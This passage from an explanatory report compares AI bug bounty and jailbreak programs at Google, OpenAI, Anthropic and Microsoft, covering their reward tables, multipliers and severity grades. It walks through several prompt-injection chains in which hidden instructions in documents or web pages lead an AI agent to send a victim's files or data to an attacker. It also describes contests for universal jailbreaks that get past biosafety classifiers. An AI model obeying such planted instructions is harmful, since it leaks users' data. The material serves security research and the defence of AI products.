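The lack of a discrete fix can't be a decisive reason, because Google already pays for problems that lack one. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover "abuse risks", which are often inherent in a product feature and call for protections against misuse at scale rather than switching the feature off. The difficulty of telling jailbreaks apart is a stronger reason, because a vendor that paid for every rewording could owe an unlimited number of bounties.

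The argument about the user's own session holds for rude language but not for the most dangerous outputs. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims are people who never used the chatbot. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that vendors should pay for reports of such cases because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. It also points out that many people already look for these flaws and post them on Twitter for fun.

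A feedback button gives those people no financial reason to tell the vendor first, so some harmful outputs probably go unreported. The essay gives no figures on how many, and people may still report a good share of them without pay. Google evidently heard the complaint too, since Brown and Jaycox said its researchers had consistently asked for a wider scope. They also said Google planned to give some of these researchers grants to study jailbreaks and help it work out how to classify and deduplicate them.

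### Private contests for dangerous jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic have instead paid for a small class of jailbreaks under special rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first "true universal jailbreak". Entrants had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial wins. The contest covered only GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI took applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026. It invited trusted specialists, vetted other applicants and required everyone to keep their prompts and findings confidential.

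These conditions remove most of the difficulties that keep jailbreaks out of ordinary programs. Because the questions are fixed, a triager knows what counts as success. Because OpenAI pays the full prize only once, it doesn't have to decide whether the next jailbreak is different enough to earn another $25,000. The drawback is that the contest covers very little. A jailbreak that answered four of the questions, or one that worked only in ChatGPT, did not qualify for the main prize.

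Anthropic's jailbreak bounty has grown from short contests into a continuing program. In August 2024, the company offered up to $15,000 for novel universal jailbreaks. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for getting past a then-unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers guard a model against jailbreaks, in this case ones that could reveal information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

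Anthropic's current program, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably works across a wide range of prompts, whereas a narrow one depends on the particular question. Rewards scale with how detailed and accurate the answers are, so partial success can earn something. Researchers apply to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful questions and free access to the model for testing.

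Focusing on the classifiers also partly answers OpenAI's old objection about fixes. When a jailbreak gets past a classifier, Anthropic can improve that safeguard and may not have to retrain the whole model.

Universal jailbreaks were rare in another Anthropic contest. It had eight levels and offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass them all using different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which suggests that deciding whether a jailbreak is universal takes some judgment.

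Outside these contests, vendors and researchers can disagree about whether a reported jailbreak is worth worrying about. In June 2026, a researcher presented what looked like dangerous outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. By July, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to score the severity of jailbreaks.

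Anthropic's early draft covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and grades them from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

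If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have scored much higher than one that does so now, when every scanner detects it.

The draft handles unreliable results more flexibly than CVSS does. A jailbreak scores lower for new capability if it produces many outputs and only an expert can pick out the ones that work. Anthropic can still raise the final grade when a single output is serious enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique rarely works. Anthropic now accepts reports of such jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, but its announcement of the scale doesn't mention payment.

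## Separate AI programs at Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI each run a separate program for AI flaws, with its own rules and maximum reward. Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), announced on 6 October 2025, has base rewards of up to $20,000. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty opened in March 2026 with a maximum reward of $7,500, when OpenAI was offering up to $100,000 for conventional flaws. Some flaws could fit either OpenAI program, and the choice of program can then affect the reward more than the flaw's severity does.

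### Google's reward table

Before October 2025, Google handled AI flaws under its Abuse VRP, a program for product features that people can misuse. Under an earlier version of that program's rules, Google offered $100 to $13,337, depending on how likely the abuse was and how much damage it could do. The AI program sets the base reward by what the attack achieves and which product it affects, so reviewers don't need to estimate a probability before they look up the amount. That estimate would be awkward to make for attacks that work only some of the time.

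Google sorts its AI products into three tiers:

- Flagship: AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar
- Standard: AI features in AI Studio (a tool for developers who build on Google's models), Jules (a coding agent) and the other Workspace applications
- Other: AI features elsewhere in Google's products, with certain exceptions

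There are eight attack categories. These are the highest base rewards as of the launch:

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Obtains a victim's sensitive data without approval | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
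| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting HTML code on a Google-branded page that other people see | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to the environment in which a victim's AI works | $5,000 |
| Access control | Obtains data that should be off limits | Less than $5,000 |
| Unauthorized use | Turns on server-side features without permission | Less than $5,000 |
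| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the product from working for someone else | Less than $5,000 ($100 in standard products) |

SecurityWeek reported the amounts for rogue actions and data exfiltration. Google pays up to $5,000 for phishing and model theft (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*) and for context manipulation (Particle.news, *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*). The lowest reward in the table is $100, for denial of service (VPNHub, *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*).

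The largest drop in rewards for flagship products, from $15,000 to $5,000, comes after the top two categories. Google pays most when an attack reaches a victim's account or data, and much less when it only makes such harm easier, as with phishing enablement. In that category, the planted code has to appear without a warning that the content comes from a user, and Google has to find it convincing enough to fool someone, but the researcher doesn't have to steal a password.

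The $5,000 limit for model theft looks low, because a flagship model's parameters are presumably worth far more to a competitor. It may be low because the program covers only attacks that depend on interacting with the model, such as working out its parameters by sending it many questions. Copying the files from a server would fall under a different program.

Google's maximum reward is higher for attacks that change data than for attacks that steal it, but only in flagship products. In Gmail, a flagship product, the maximum is $20,000 for reporting a hidden instruction that makes the AI delete a victim's messages and $15,000 for one that makes it send them to the attacker. In Jules, a standard product, the maximum is $15,000 for both kinds of attack.

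A change to someone's data counts as a rogue action only if it also has a clear security impact. An email that makes Gemini add a meaningless event to the victim's calendar changes the victim's data, but Google could reasonably decide that nobody's security has suffered. An email that makes Gemini share the whole calendar with a stranger is a much stronger case. Fixed amounts leave reviewers fewer decisions about money, but they must still decide whether an attack belongs in the row that pays $20,000.

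### How report quality changes the amount

The highest base reward in Google's AI program is $20,000. Multipliers can raise it to $30,000, the figure that news coverage often led with and that Infosecurity Magazine at one point called a base reward. Google took the multipliers from its general program for security flaws, whose rules in February 2025 paid one and a half times the base for an excellent report and half the base for a poor one.

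Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden instruction in a shared document makes Gemini change the victim's account settings. It is a rogue action in a flagship product, and the report includes a root-cause analysis and a mitigation that works:

$20,000 × 1.5 = $30,000

Another researcher finds that a similar document makes Gemini send the victim's files to an attacker. The base reward is $15,000, but the report leaves out several steps and Google's staff have to work out the attack for themselves:

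$15,000 × 0.5 = $7,500

With an excellent report, the second researcher would have earned $22,500. Report quality can therefore triple a reward, while demonstrating a rogue action instead of data exfiltration raises it by only a third. A researcher with a few days left is probably better off improving the report than trying to turn data exfiltration into a rogue action.

Google also adopted the novelty bonus from its general program. It said the quality and novelty multipliers together could raise a reward to "as much as $30,000", but an excellent report on a top-paying flaw reaches that amount without the novelty bonus. The bonus therefore seems to matter mainly for reports that are good but not excellent, or for categories with a lower base reward.

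### One panel for security and abuse

Google labels its categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6, according to TechRadar. S and A presumably stand for security and abuse, which Google now covers in a single table.

One attack can fit more than one category. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction that the victim's Gemini assistant saves to its long-term memory. This is context manipulation, with a maximum reward of $5,000. If the saved instruction later makes Gemini send the victim's email to the attacker, the attack also counts as sensitive data exfiltration, with a maximum reward of $15,000.

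Google said a single panel would review all rewards and "issue the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables". The panel doesn't add the amounts from the two tables together. In this example, the researcher should be considered for $15,000 even if the report described the attack as context manipulation.

Researchers often can't tell how Google will classify a flaw, and under this rule they don't lose money for picking the wrong label. Google designed the program using feedback from people who had reported AI flaws to the Abuse VRP, partly to make the scope of AI rewards clearer. The rule also gives researchers a reason to follow an attack through to its worst consequence, since showing that the saved instruction can steal email triples the maximum reward.

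### OpenAI's two programs

OpenAI started with a single program, for conventional flaws, and has raised its rewards faster than those for AI flaws:

| Date | Maximum for security flaws | Maximum for AI safety flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $20,000 | Excluded from the program |
| March 2025 | $100,000 | No public program |
| March 2026 | $100,000 | $7,500 |
| November 2026 | $100,000 base, about $172,000 with bonuses | No increase announced |

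The fivefold increase in March 2025 was for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). OpenAI also introduced temporary bonuses for certain types of flaw then.

The Safety Bug Bounty, which followed a year later, accepts problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI divides them into three categories:

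- Agentic risks: besides prompt injection against a victim's agent, this covers an OpenAI agent that does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, or takes some other action that could plausibly cause material harm.
- Proprietary information: this covers any flaw that exposes OpenAI's secrets, including those about its models' reasoning.
- Account and platform integrity: besides ban evasion and automated use, this covers manipulating the signals that make an account look trustworthy.

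The agentic category includes risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Researchers who test these connections must follow the terms of service of any other company involved. This could rule out some realistic tests, because a company that lets ChatGPT read its customers' files may not allow outside researchers to attack the connection.

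To earn OpenAI's maximum reward of $7,500, a report must describe a high-severity, consistently reproducible flaw and include clear recommendations for fixing or mitigating it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI has discretion over whether to pay and how much.

Google pays 50% extra for a useful mitigation, whereas OpenAI requires one for its top safety reward. OpenAI's requirement is hard to meet for prompt injection because nobody has a reliable general defense. A researcher can still recommend a narrower one, such as making the agent ask the user before it sends a file to a new address.

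Google and OpenAI can offer very different rewards for the same attack. If an email makes an assistant send a victim's files to an attacker, Google offers up to $15,000 before multipliers in a flagship product, while OpenAI offers up to $7,500 for an excellent report. Google's maximum would fall to $7,500 if the report were poor.

### How OpenAI routes reports

Both OpenAI programs run on Bugcrowd, and the safety program follows the security program's rules with some additions. OpenAI may move a report from one to the other "depending on scope and ownership". "Ownership" probably means which team is responsible for the affected system, though OpenAI didn't define it in the announcement.

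A researcher who asks ChatGPT's agent for a sales report and receives another company's file might assume that the model made a mistake and report it to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. If OpenAI's staff then discovered that the server never checked who was allowed to open the file, they would probably move the report to the Security Bug Bounty, which handles permission flaws.

A report could also move from the security program to the safety program. For example, a researcher might tell the security program that an attacker can read a victim's files through ChatGPT. Staff might then find that every permission check worked correctly, and that the agent was allowed to open the files but then followed a hidden instruction to send them elsewhere. This is third-party prompt injection, which is on the safety program's list.

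OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which rewards apply after a transfer. Presumably the program that accepts the report sets the reward. The transfer would then keep a report from being rejected over a wrong label, but it wouldn't guarantee the researcher the higher of the two amounts, whereas Google's panel is supposed to award the higher one.

### The increase of November 2026

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced higher rewards for reports of security flaws. It now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, Codex and the API platform (which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models), according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

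The base maximum for exceptional flaws stayed at $100,000. Most researchers will never find one, so the increases lower down probably matter more to them than the $172,000 in the headlines. That figure depends on three bonuses, each of which works as a multiplier:

- Quality: a high-quality report earns more, particularly if it includes a reliable proof of concept.
- Loyalty: the program has five levels, with larger bonuses at higher levels.
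- Campaigns: OpenAI sets aside extra money for short periods in which researchers test newly launched features.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* describes one of OpenAI's payout examples. A researcher finds an exceptional flaw in a new ChatGPT feature, writes an excellent report and has reached the top loyalty level, called "31337" (hacker spelling for "elite"). The campaign multiplier is 1.30, the quality multiplier is 1.15 and the total is $171,925. The article doesn't give the loyalty multiplier, but the other numbers are enough to work it out:

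1. The campaign bonus raises the base to $100,000 × 1.30 = $130,000.
2. The quality bonus raises that to $130,000 × 1.15 = $149,500.
3. The loyalty multiplier must be $171,925 ÷ $149,500 = 1.15.

The example also shows that each bonus applies to the total after the previous one. If OpenAI had calculated all three from the base and added them up, the total would have been $160,000.

The same multipliers would raise a $30,000 reward for a critical flaw to about $51,600. A newcomer who found a critical flaw in an older feature would get no campaign bonus and probably little or no loyalty bonus, so an excellent report would earn at most about $34,500.

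OpenAI is applying the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and paying the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. If a researcher had received $4,000 in mid-October for a flaw that would now earn $16,000, OpenAI would pay another $12,000. The calculation includes the base and loyalty awards, so reports don't appear to gain quality or campaign bonuses retroactively.

OpenAI wrote that it wanted outsiders to look for flaws "that our testing may have missed". Its engineers already use OpenAI's models to find vulnerabilities, reproduce them and test fixes. If those models catch most of the easier flaws, the remaining ones should take outsiders longer to find, which would justify higher rewards. OpenAI may also have been responding to competition, since Punto Informatico described its earlier rewards as rather low compared with other companies'.

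The safety rewards don't seem to have risen. The opening of OpenAI's announcement, as carried by Targeted News Service, refers specifically to the Security Bug Bounty, and neither Pogorelec nor Punto Informatico mentions a change to the Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI could have changed the safety program separately, but its last known maximum is $7,500. Even if OpenAI applied all three bonuses to safety reports at the rates in its example, the maximum would be only about $12,900.

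### What a separate program makes possible

The main advantage of a separate program is that it can have different rules. If someone reported that an agent could be made to misuse OpenAI's website at scale without bypassing a permission check, a normal security program would probably reject the report. The safety program can accept it because the harm is enough to qualify. It can also set a minimum success rate for prompt injection without applying one to conventional flaws, most of which work every time.

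Neither company has fully separate reviewers for its AI program. Google uses one panel for security and abuse. At OpenAI, a team responsible for both programs checks the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Shared review is probably better, because someone who knows only language models could overlook a missing permission check, and someone who knows only web security could dismiss a real prompt injection as odd model behavior.

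Separate limits also make the cost of a new category easier to control. A vendor can't know in advance how many valid prompt injections people will find, and the number may be very large. If OpenAI received 200 safety reports that deserved the top reward of $7,500, it would owe $1.5 million. At the $30,000 maximum for critical security flaws, the same reports would cost $6 million. OpenAI hasn't said that this is why it chose $7,500, but a low limit is a sensible precaution.

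A vendor with separate programs can adjust each one on its own. SecurityWeek reported that Google phased out some bonuses for flaws in its Chrome browser after a surge in AI-driven submissions. It could do this without changing what it pays for a rogue action in Gemini. The drawback is that changing one program can widen the gap in rewards between them. This happened for many flaws in November, when OpenAI raised rewards in only one of its two programs.

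### When a flaw fits both programs

The gap matters most when an attack combines an AI flaw with a conventional one. Imagine a connector that lets ChatGPT's agent search a company's files:

1. An attacker shares a document that contains hidden instructions.
2. An employee asks the agent to summarize the document, and the agent follows the instructions.
3. The agent requests a salary file that the employee isn't allowed to open.
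4. The connector fails to check the employee's permissions and returns the file.
5. The agent sends the file to the attacker.

The agent shouldn't have obeyed the document, and the connector shouldn't have returned the file. Fixing either problem would stop this particular attack. OpenAI could treat the report as prompt injection, which belongs in the safety program, or as a missing permission check, which belongs in the security program. Assuming that the connector counts as part of a core product, the maximum rewards would be:

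| Classification | Base maximum | With all three bonuses | Base compared with the safety program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety flaw | $7,500 | No bonuses announced | |
| Critical security flaw | $30,000 | About $51,600 | 4 times as much |
| Exceptional security flaw | $100,000 | $171,925 | About 13 times as much |

With every bonus included, the highest security reward is about 23 times the highest safety reward. A salary file from one company would probably not count as exceptional, so the fourfold difference is more realistic in that case. A connector that exposed every customer's files might qualify for the highest security reward.

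If ownership refers to the team that has to fix the problem, the reward could depend on how OpenAI divides work among its staff, which an outside researcher can't see. Two attacks that expose the same file might earn very different amounts because one team maintains the agent and another maintains the connector.

A careful researcher would try to separate the two problems by testing whether an ordinary request to the connector also returns the salary file. If it does, the missing check is a conventional flaw that can be exploited without the model, and the researcher can report it to the security program with much less room for dispute. This also helps OpenAI, whose engineers get a simple flaw they can reproduce every time. But the researcher then has less reason to spend days documenting the prompt injection, which could still be dangerous after OpenAI repairs the connector.

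An attack that relies on prompt injection alone can't be split this way. If the employee is allowed to open the salary file, every permission check works, so there is no conventional flaw to report. The attacker gets the same file, but the maximum reward is $7,500.

One reasonable argument for paying less in such cases is that a flaw in a server may expose everyone's data at once, while an indirect prompt injection usually needs each victim's agent to read the attacker's text. This supports a lower reward for an injection that reaches a few people, but it is a weaker reason to cap rewards for all injections, because a hidden instruction on a popular website could reach thousands of agents in a day.

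Maximum rewards also exaggerate the usual difference between the programs. Before the November increase, OpenAI paid the security firm Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that let people read private chats, according to Punto Informatico. The security program's maximum was far higher, but the firm received less than the top safety reward. The same article gives access to users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw worth up to $100,000, so the amount doesn't depend only on what an attack achieves.

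Google has a similar boundary between its AI program and its other programs, though the gap in rewards is smaller. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* have offered up to $101,010 for a breach of the systems that run its cloud services, about five times the highest base reward for an AI flaw. A prompt injection that led to such a breach would earn much more under the cloud rules. Google promises to pay the highest amount "across the abuse and security tables", so the finder would get the cloud reward if that includes the cloud table, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

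OpenAI could adopt a similar rule and pay the higher amount whenever a finding qualifies for both programs. The researcher with the salary file would then be eligible for up to $30,000 regardless of which team fixed the flaw. The rule would encourage researchers to attach a weak conventional flaw to every prompt injection, so OpenAI's staff would have to check whether the conventional flaw contributed to the harm. Rewards for prompt injections with no conventional flaw would still be capped at $7,500 unless OpenAI raised the limit.

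## AI findings inside an ordinary reward table at Microsoft

Microsoft's reward table for Copilot, its consumer assistant, has 12 rows for web flaws and two for AI flaws. The AI rows have some of the lowest rewards. In May 2026 Microsoft offered $8,000 for an excellent report on a critical AI flaw, the same as for one on cross-site scripting, and $30,000 for one on code injection.

### The two AI categories

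One of the AI rows is inference manipulation. Inference means running a trained model on an input, and an attacker manipulates it by changing the model's response to a particular request without changing the model. Prompt injection is the main example. Microsoft also includes input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input so that the model produces a wrong output, such as doctoring an image so that a classifier mislabels it.

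The other row is inferential information disclosure, for attacks that work out hidden information by using the model itself.

Microsoft introduced both categories in August 2023, with a looser definition of prompt injection than it uses now. According to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), an injected instruction counted if it made the model perform a completely different task. Microsoft now also requires a specific security impact. A web page that made Copilot answer another user's questions in rhyme might have counted in 2023, but today it would be a content issue, which normally earns no reward.

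### How Microsoft grades them

Microsoft classifies the severity of vulnerabilities in AI systems as critical, important, moderate or low. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click a link, the flaw is rated important, which halves the award in the AI rows of the reward table.

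Whether an attack requires user interaction is less clear for an assistant than for a website. Suppose Copilot reads a hidden instruction only because the victim asked it to summarize a page. The victim did something, so "important" seems the right grade, but a researcher could argue that asking for summaries is normal use of Copilot and the attack needs nothing more. The classification gives "one or more clicks" as its example of user interaction and doesn't mention questions typed into a chat.

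For inferential disclosure, the grade depends on what the attacker learns and how sensitive it is. These are the highest grades for each type of attack, with the most that each could earn in Copilot in May 2026:

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Highest grade | Highest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | The model's architecture or weights | Critical | $8,000 |
| Attribute inference | An unknown detail of a training record | Important | $4,000 |
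| Training data reconstruction | A close copy of a training record | Important | $4,000 |
| Input extraction | What another user typed | Important | $4,000 |
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | $1,000 |
| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | $1,000 |

Only model stealing can earn $8,000, and that reward may be hard to collect. In May, Microsoft told researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so it could decline a report about stealing one of those models. For most researchers, the realistic maximum in this row is $4,000.

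Microsoft grades web flaws by a different document, its severity classification for online services, and the two don't always treat the same harm alike. Microsoft puts customer data in its most sensitive class, "highly confidential", and rates a missing access check that exposes another customer's sensitive data as critical. Imagine that an attacker obtains a stranger's private message to Copilot:

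- If the server failed to check who was asking, the flaw is critical broken access control, worth up to $20,000.
- If a hidden instruction made Copilot send the message out with no action by the victim, it is critical inference manipulation, worth up to $8,000.
- If the attacker coaxed the message out of the model with a carefully written prompt, it is input extraction, which can't be graded above important and earns up to $4,000.

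The victim loses the same message in each case. The difference may partly reflect scale, because one missing check can expose every customer. But input extraction also needs no action by the victim, and an attacker who can do it once may well be able to repeat it, so it is hard to see why it should always rank below a zero-click injection.

The comparison with cross-site scripting (XSS) is easier to defend, because XSS lets an attacker act inside a victim's session on a website, and prompt injection can make an assistant act for the attacker in much the same way. Microsoft also grades the two similarly. It rates an XSS flaw that exposes the victim's session as critical if the attack requires no action from the victim, and as important otherwise.

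### How the top AI award rose and then fell

After trying out the idea in an invitation-only research challenge, Microsoft opened the program on 12 October 2023 with awards of up to $15,000. The first product in scope was the AI-powered version of Bing, including Bing Chat and an image generator. The reward table had three rows, all for AI flaws. Two remain, and the third was model manipulation, which means tampering with a model during training, for example by adding poisoned records to its training data.

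Copilot replaced Bing in the bounty program in April 2024, and Microsoft raised the awards that November. In December 2024 Microsoft offered up to $30,000 in each of the three AI rows, so a reviewer's choice among them didn't affect the maximum award. The table had no rows for web flaws. Microsoft considered flaws in Copilot's related online services under its Microsoft 365 program instead.

Microsoft added web flaws to the table in January 2025. In February it began using the online-services classification alongside the AI one and started paying for moderate-severity flaws, up to $5,000 according to Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Expands Copilot Bug Bounty Program, Increases Payouts* reported that the overall maximum was still $30,000.

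The overall maximum hasn't changed since, but AI flaws no longer qualify for it. These are the awards for inference manipulation before and after the change:

| Severity and report quality | December 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Critical, medium | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Critical, low | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Important, high | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Important, medium | $6,000 | $2,500 |
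| Important, low | $4,000 | $1,250 |
| Moderate, high | $0 | $1,000 |

The top award fell by 73%. In December 2024, even a poor report on a critical prompt injection earned $12,000, more than an excellent one earned in May 2026. Rewards rose only at the moderate grade, which had previously paid nothing.

Microsoft probably lowered these rewards on 16 May 2025, when its revision history lists an updated award table without describing the changes. The other possible date is January 2025, when it added the web flaws. The revision history gives no reason. Microsoft may have received more prompt injections than it wanted to pay for at the old rates, or decided that they did about as much damage as XSS once both were in the same table.

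In September 2025 Microsoft removed model manipulation from the table to match its severity classification. Few outsiders could have earned that award anyway, because the 2023 definition required a researcher to show that the poisoning affected the final model, which would be very hard without access to Microsoft's training process.

### The amounts in 2026

In May 2026 the highest awards in the Copilot table were as follows:

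| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection; unsafe deserialization (rebuilding a program object from data that an attacker can alter) | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Broken access control; server-side request forgery; SQL and command injection; authentication flaws | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Cross-site scripting and four other web flaws | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
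| Inference manipulation; inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Low-severity flaws earned nothing in any row of the table. Microsoft may pay more than the listed amounts, depending on a flaw's severity and impact and the quality of the report.

Severity often matters more than the type of flaw. For example, a critical prompt injection earned more than a moderate code injection. However, the most serious code injections earned almost four times as much as the most serious prompt injections.

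### One leak that fits several rows

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a web page. A victim opens the page in Microsoft's Edge browser and asks Copilot for a summary. Copilot follows the instruction, takes the victim's home address from an earlier conversation and sends it to the researcher's server. (In a real test, both accounts would belong to the researcher.) Microsoft grades the flaw as important because the victim had to ask for the summary, and the report is excellent. At the May 2026 rates, four rows are worth considering:

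| Row | Does the leak fit? | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | Yes, because the hidden text changed Copilot's response | $4,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | Arguably, because the victim had typed the address into Copilot | $4,000 |
| Information disclosure | Probably, because private data reached the attacker | $6,000 |
| Broken access control | No, because Copilot was allowed to read the victim's conversations | $10,000 |

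If a submission qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest. Assuming the first three rows all apply, the researcher would get $6,000 rather than their total of $14,000. The leak doesn't qualify for the $10,000 award.

If the attack worked without any action by the victim, it would be rated critical. Inference manipulation would then pay $8,000 and information disclosure $12,000, and the researcher would get the higher amount. Inferential disclosure would still pay $4,000, because input extraction can't be rated critical.

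The reward depends largely on whether Microsoft accepts that a prompt injection can also count as information disclosure. A reviewer could refuse because the AI classification already lists stealing another user's data as a possible result of prompt injection. The leak would then fall under inference manipulation and earn $4,000. The researcher could reply that in 2023 Microsoft described a flaw that directly reveals data as ordinary information disclosure, and that Copilot sent the address directly.

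The confusion arises because some rows name a method of attack, such as prompt injection, and others name a result, such as information disclosure, so a single attack can easily fit both. The researcher has the better argument, because the rule about the highest award would rarely be needed if every flaw fitted exactly one row. But the online-services classification has no entry for information disclosure, so a researcher can't look up what makes such a leak critical or important.

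The rule also applies between programs. Under Microsoft's December 2024 terms, a submission potentially eligible for several programs would receive the highest award from a single program. Like Google's rule, this rewards researchers for following an attack to its worst result. If a hidden instruction led Copilot to run the attacker's code on one of Microsoft's servers, the researcher could claim the $30,000 for code injection even though the attack began with a prompt.

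### Complete and Not Complete reports

At 8 a.m. Pacific Time on 20 October 2026, Microsoft changed how it grades report quality. Until then it used three levels, defined in its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* (the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles the reports). A low-quality report contained enough information to reproduce the flaw but no reliable proof of concept. A medium-quality report added a reliable proof of concept with no unnecessary steps, and a high-quality report also explained the flaw correctly and in detail.

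Microsoft (2026) replaced these levels with two, Complete and Not Complete, but still applies the old ones to reports that researchers submitted before the deadline. In mid-2025, it had taken a similar approach to flaws in .NET, its framework for building software, by reserving the highest awards for complete reports, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Boosts .NET Bounty Program Rewards to $40,000*.

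A Complete report needs everything a high-quality report did, including a reliable proof of concept and an accurate technical analysis. It must also describe the conditions for the attack and what an attacker could achieve. A report missing any required element is Not Complete. Microsoft judges the documents in the first submission, so a researcher can't count on raising the grade by sending the rest later.

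In late November 2026 the top amounts in the Copilot table were the same as in May, but everything below them had shrunk:

| Critical flaw | High quality, now Complete | Medium quality (old) | Low quality (old) | Not Complete (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $800 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,200 |
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |

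A Not Complete report earns a tenth of the full amount in each of these rows. Researchers whose reports would have been rated medium quality lose the most, since their reward for a critical prompt injection has fallen from $5,000 to $800.

This could put prompt injection reports at more of a disadvantage than reports of web flaws. An injection that works only some of the time may not count as reliable. The old definition required a proof of concept that worked reliably "within a reasonable period of time", and a script that retried the prompt until it succeeded might have met it. Researchers also can't see inside Copilot's model to explain why an injection works. Microsoft partly allows for this by asking for the root cause only "to the extent possible".

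The new grades also change when it makes sense to send a report. A researcher who spends another week on the analysis risks losing the whole award to someone faster. Suppose someone has a reliable proof of concept for a critical prompt injection but hasn't finished the analysis, and q is the chance that another researcher reports it first. Waiting is worth $8,000 × (1 − q) on average:

- Under the old grades, the unfinished report would have earned $5,000 at once, so waiting paid off only if q was below 37.5%.
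- Under the new grades it earns $800, so waiting pays off as long as q is below 90%.

This calculation assumes that the second reporter gets nothing, although Microsoft's December 2024 rules allowed it to pay something extra for a duplicate with new information. Microsoft says it wants complete reports so it can deal with flaws faster. Its engineers should spend less time asking researchers for missing details, but they may hear about some flaws later.

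### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the business applications

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the version of Copilot for work and school accounts, available in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office applications. It had its own bounty program from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest live hacking event. Microsoft offered $8,000 for top reports on critical flaws in both AI categories. Information disclosure paid the same, so a top report on a critical prompt injection that leaked information would have earned $8,000 under any of the three categories.

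Outside the event, critical flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot may still qualify for payment. Since December 2025, Microsoft has promised an award for any critical flaw that affects its online services if no other award exists, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. The promise doesn't specify how much a prompt injection in Outlook would earn, and it doesn't cover flaws rated important, such as an injection that needs the victim to click.

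Microsoft pays far more for AI flaws in Dynamics 365, its software for sales, finance and customer service, and in Power Platform, a set of tools for building business applications. Power Platform includes Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own AI agents. In November 2024 Microsoft had no AI rows in this program, and a critical information disclosure flaw normally earned up to $8,000. It added a separate table of AI awards in April 2025 and raised awards in the program that December. By March 2026, Microsoft was paying more for AI flaws in these products than for running code on a server:

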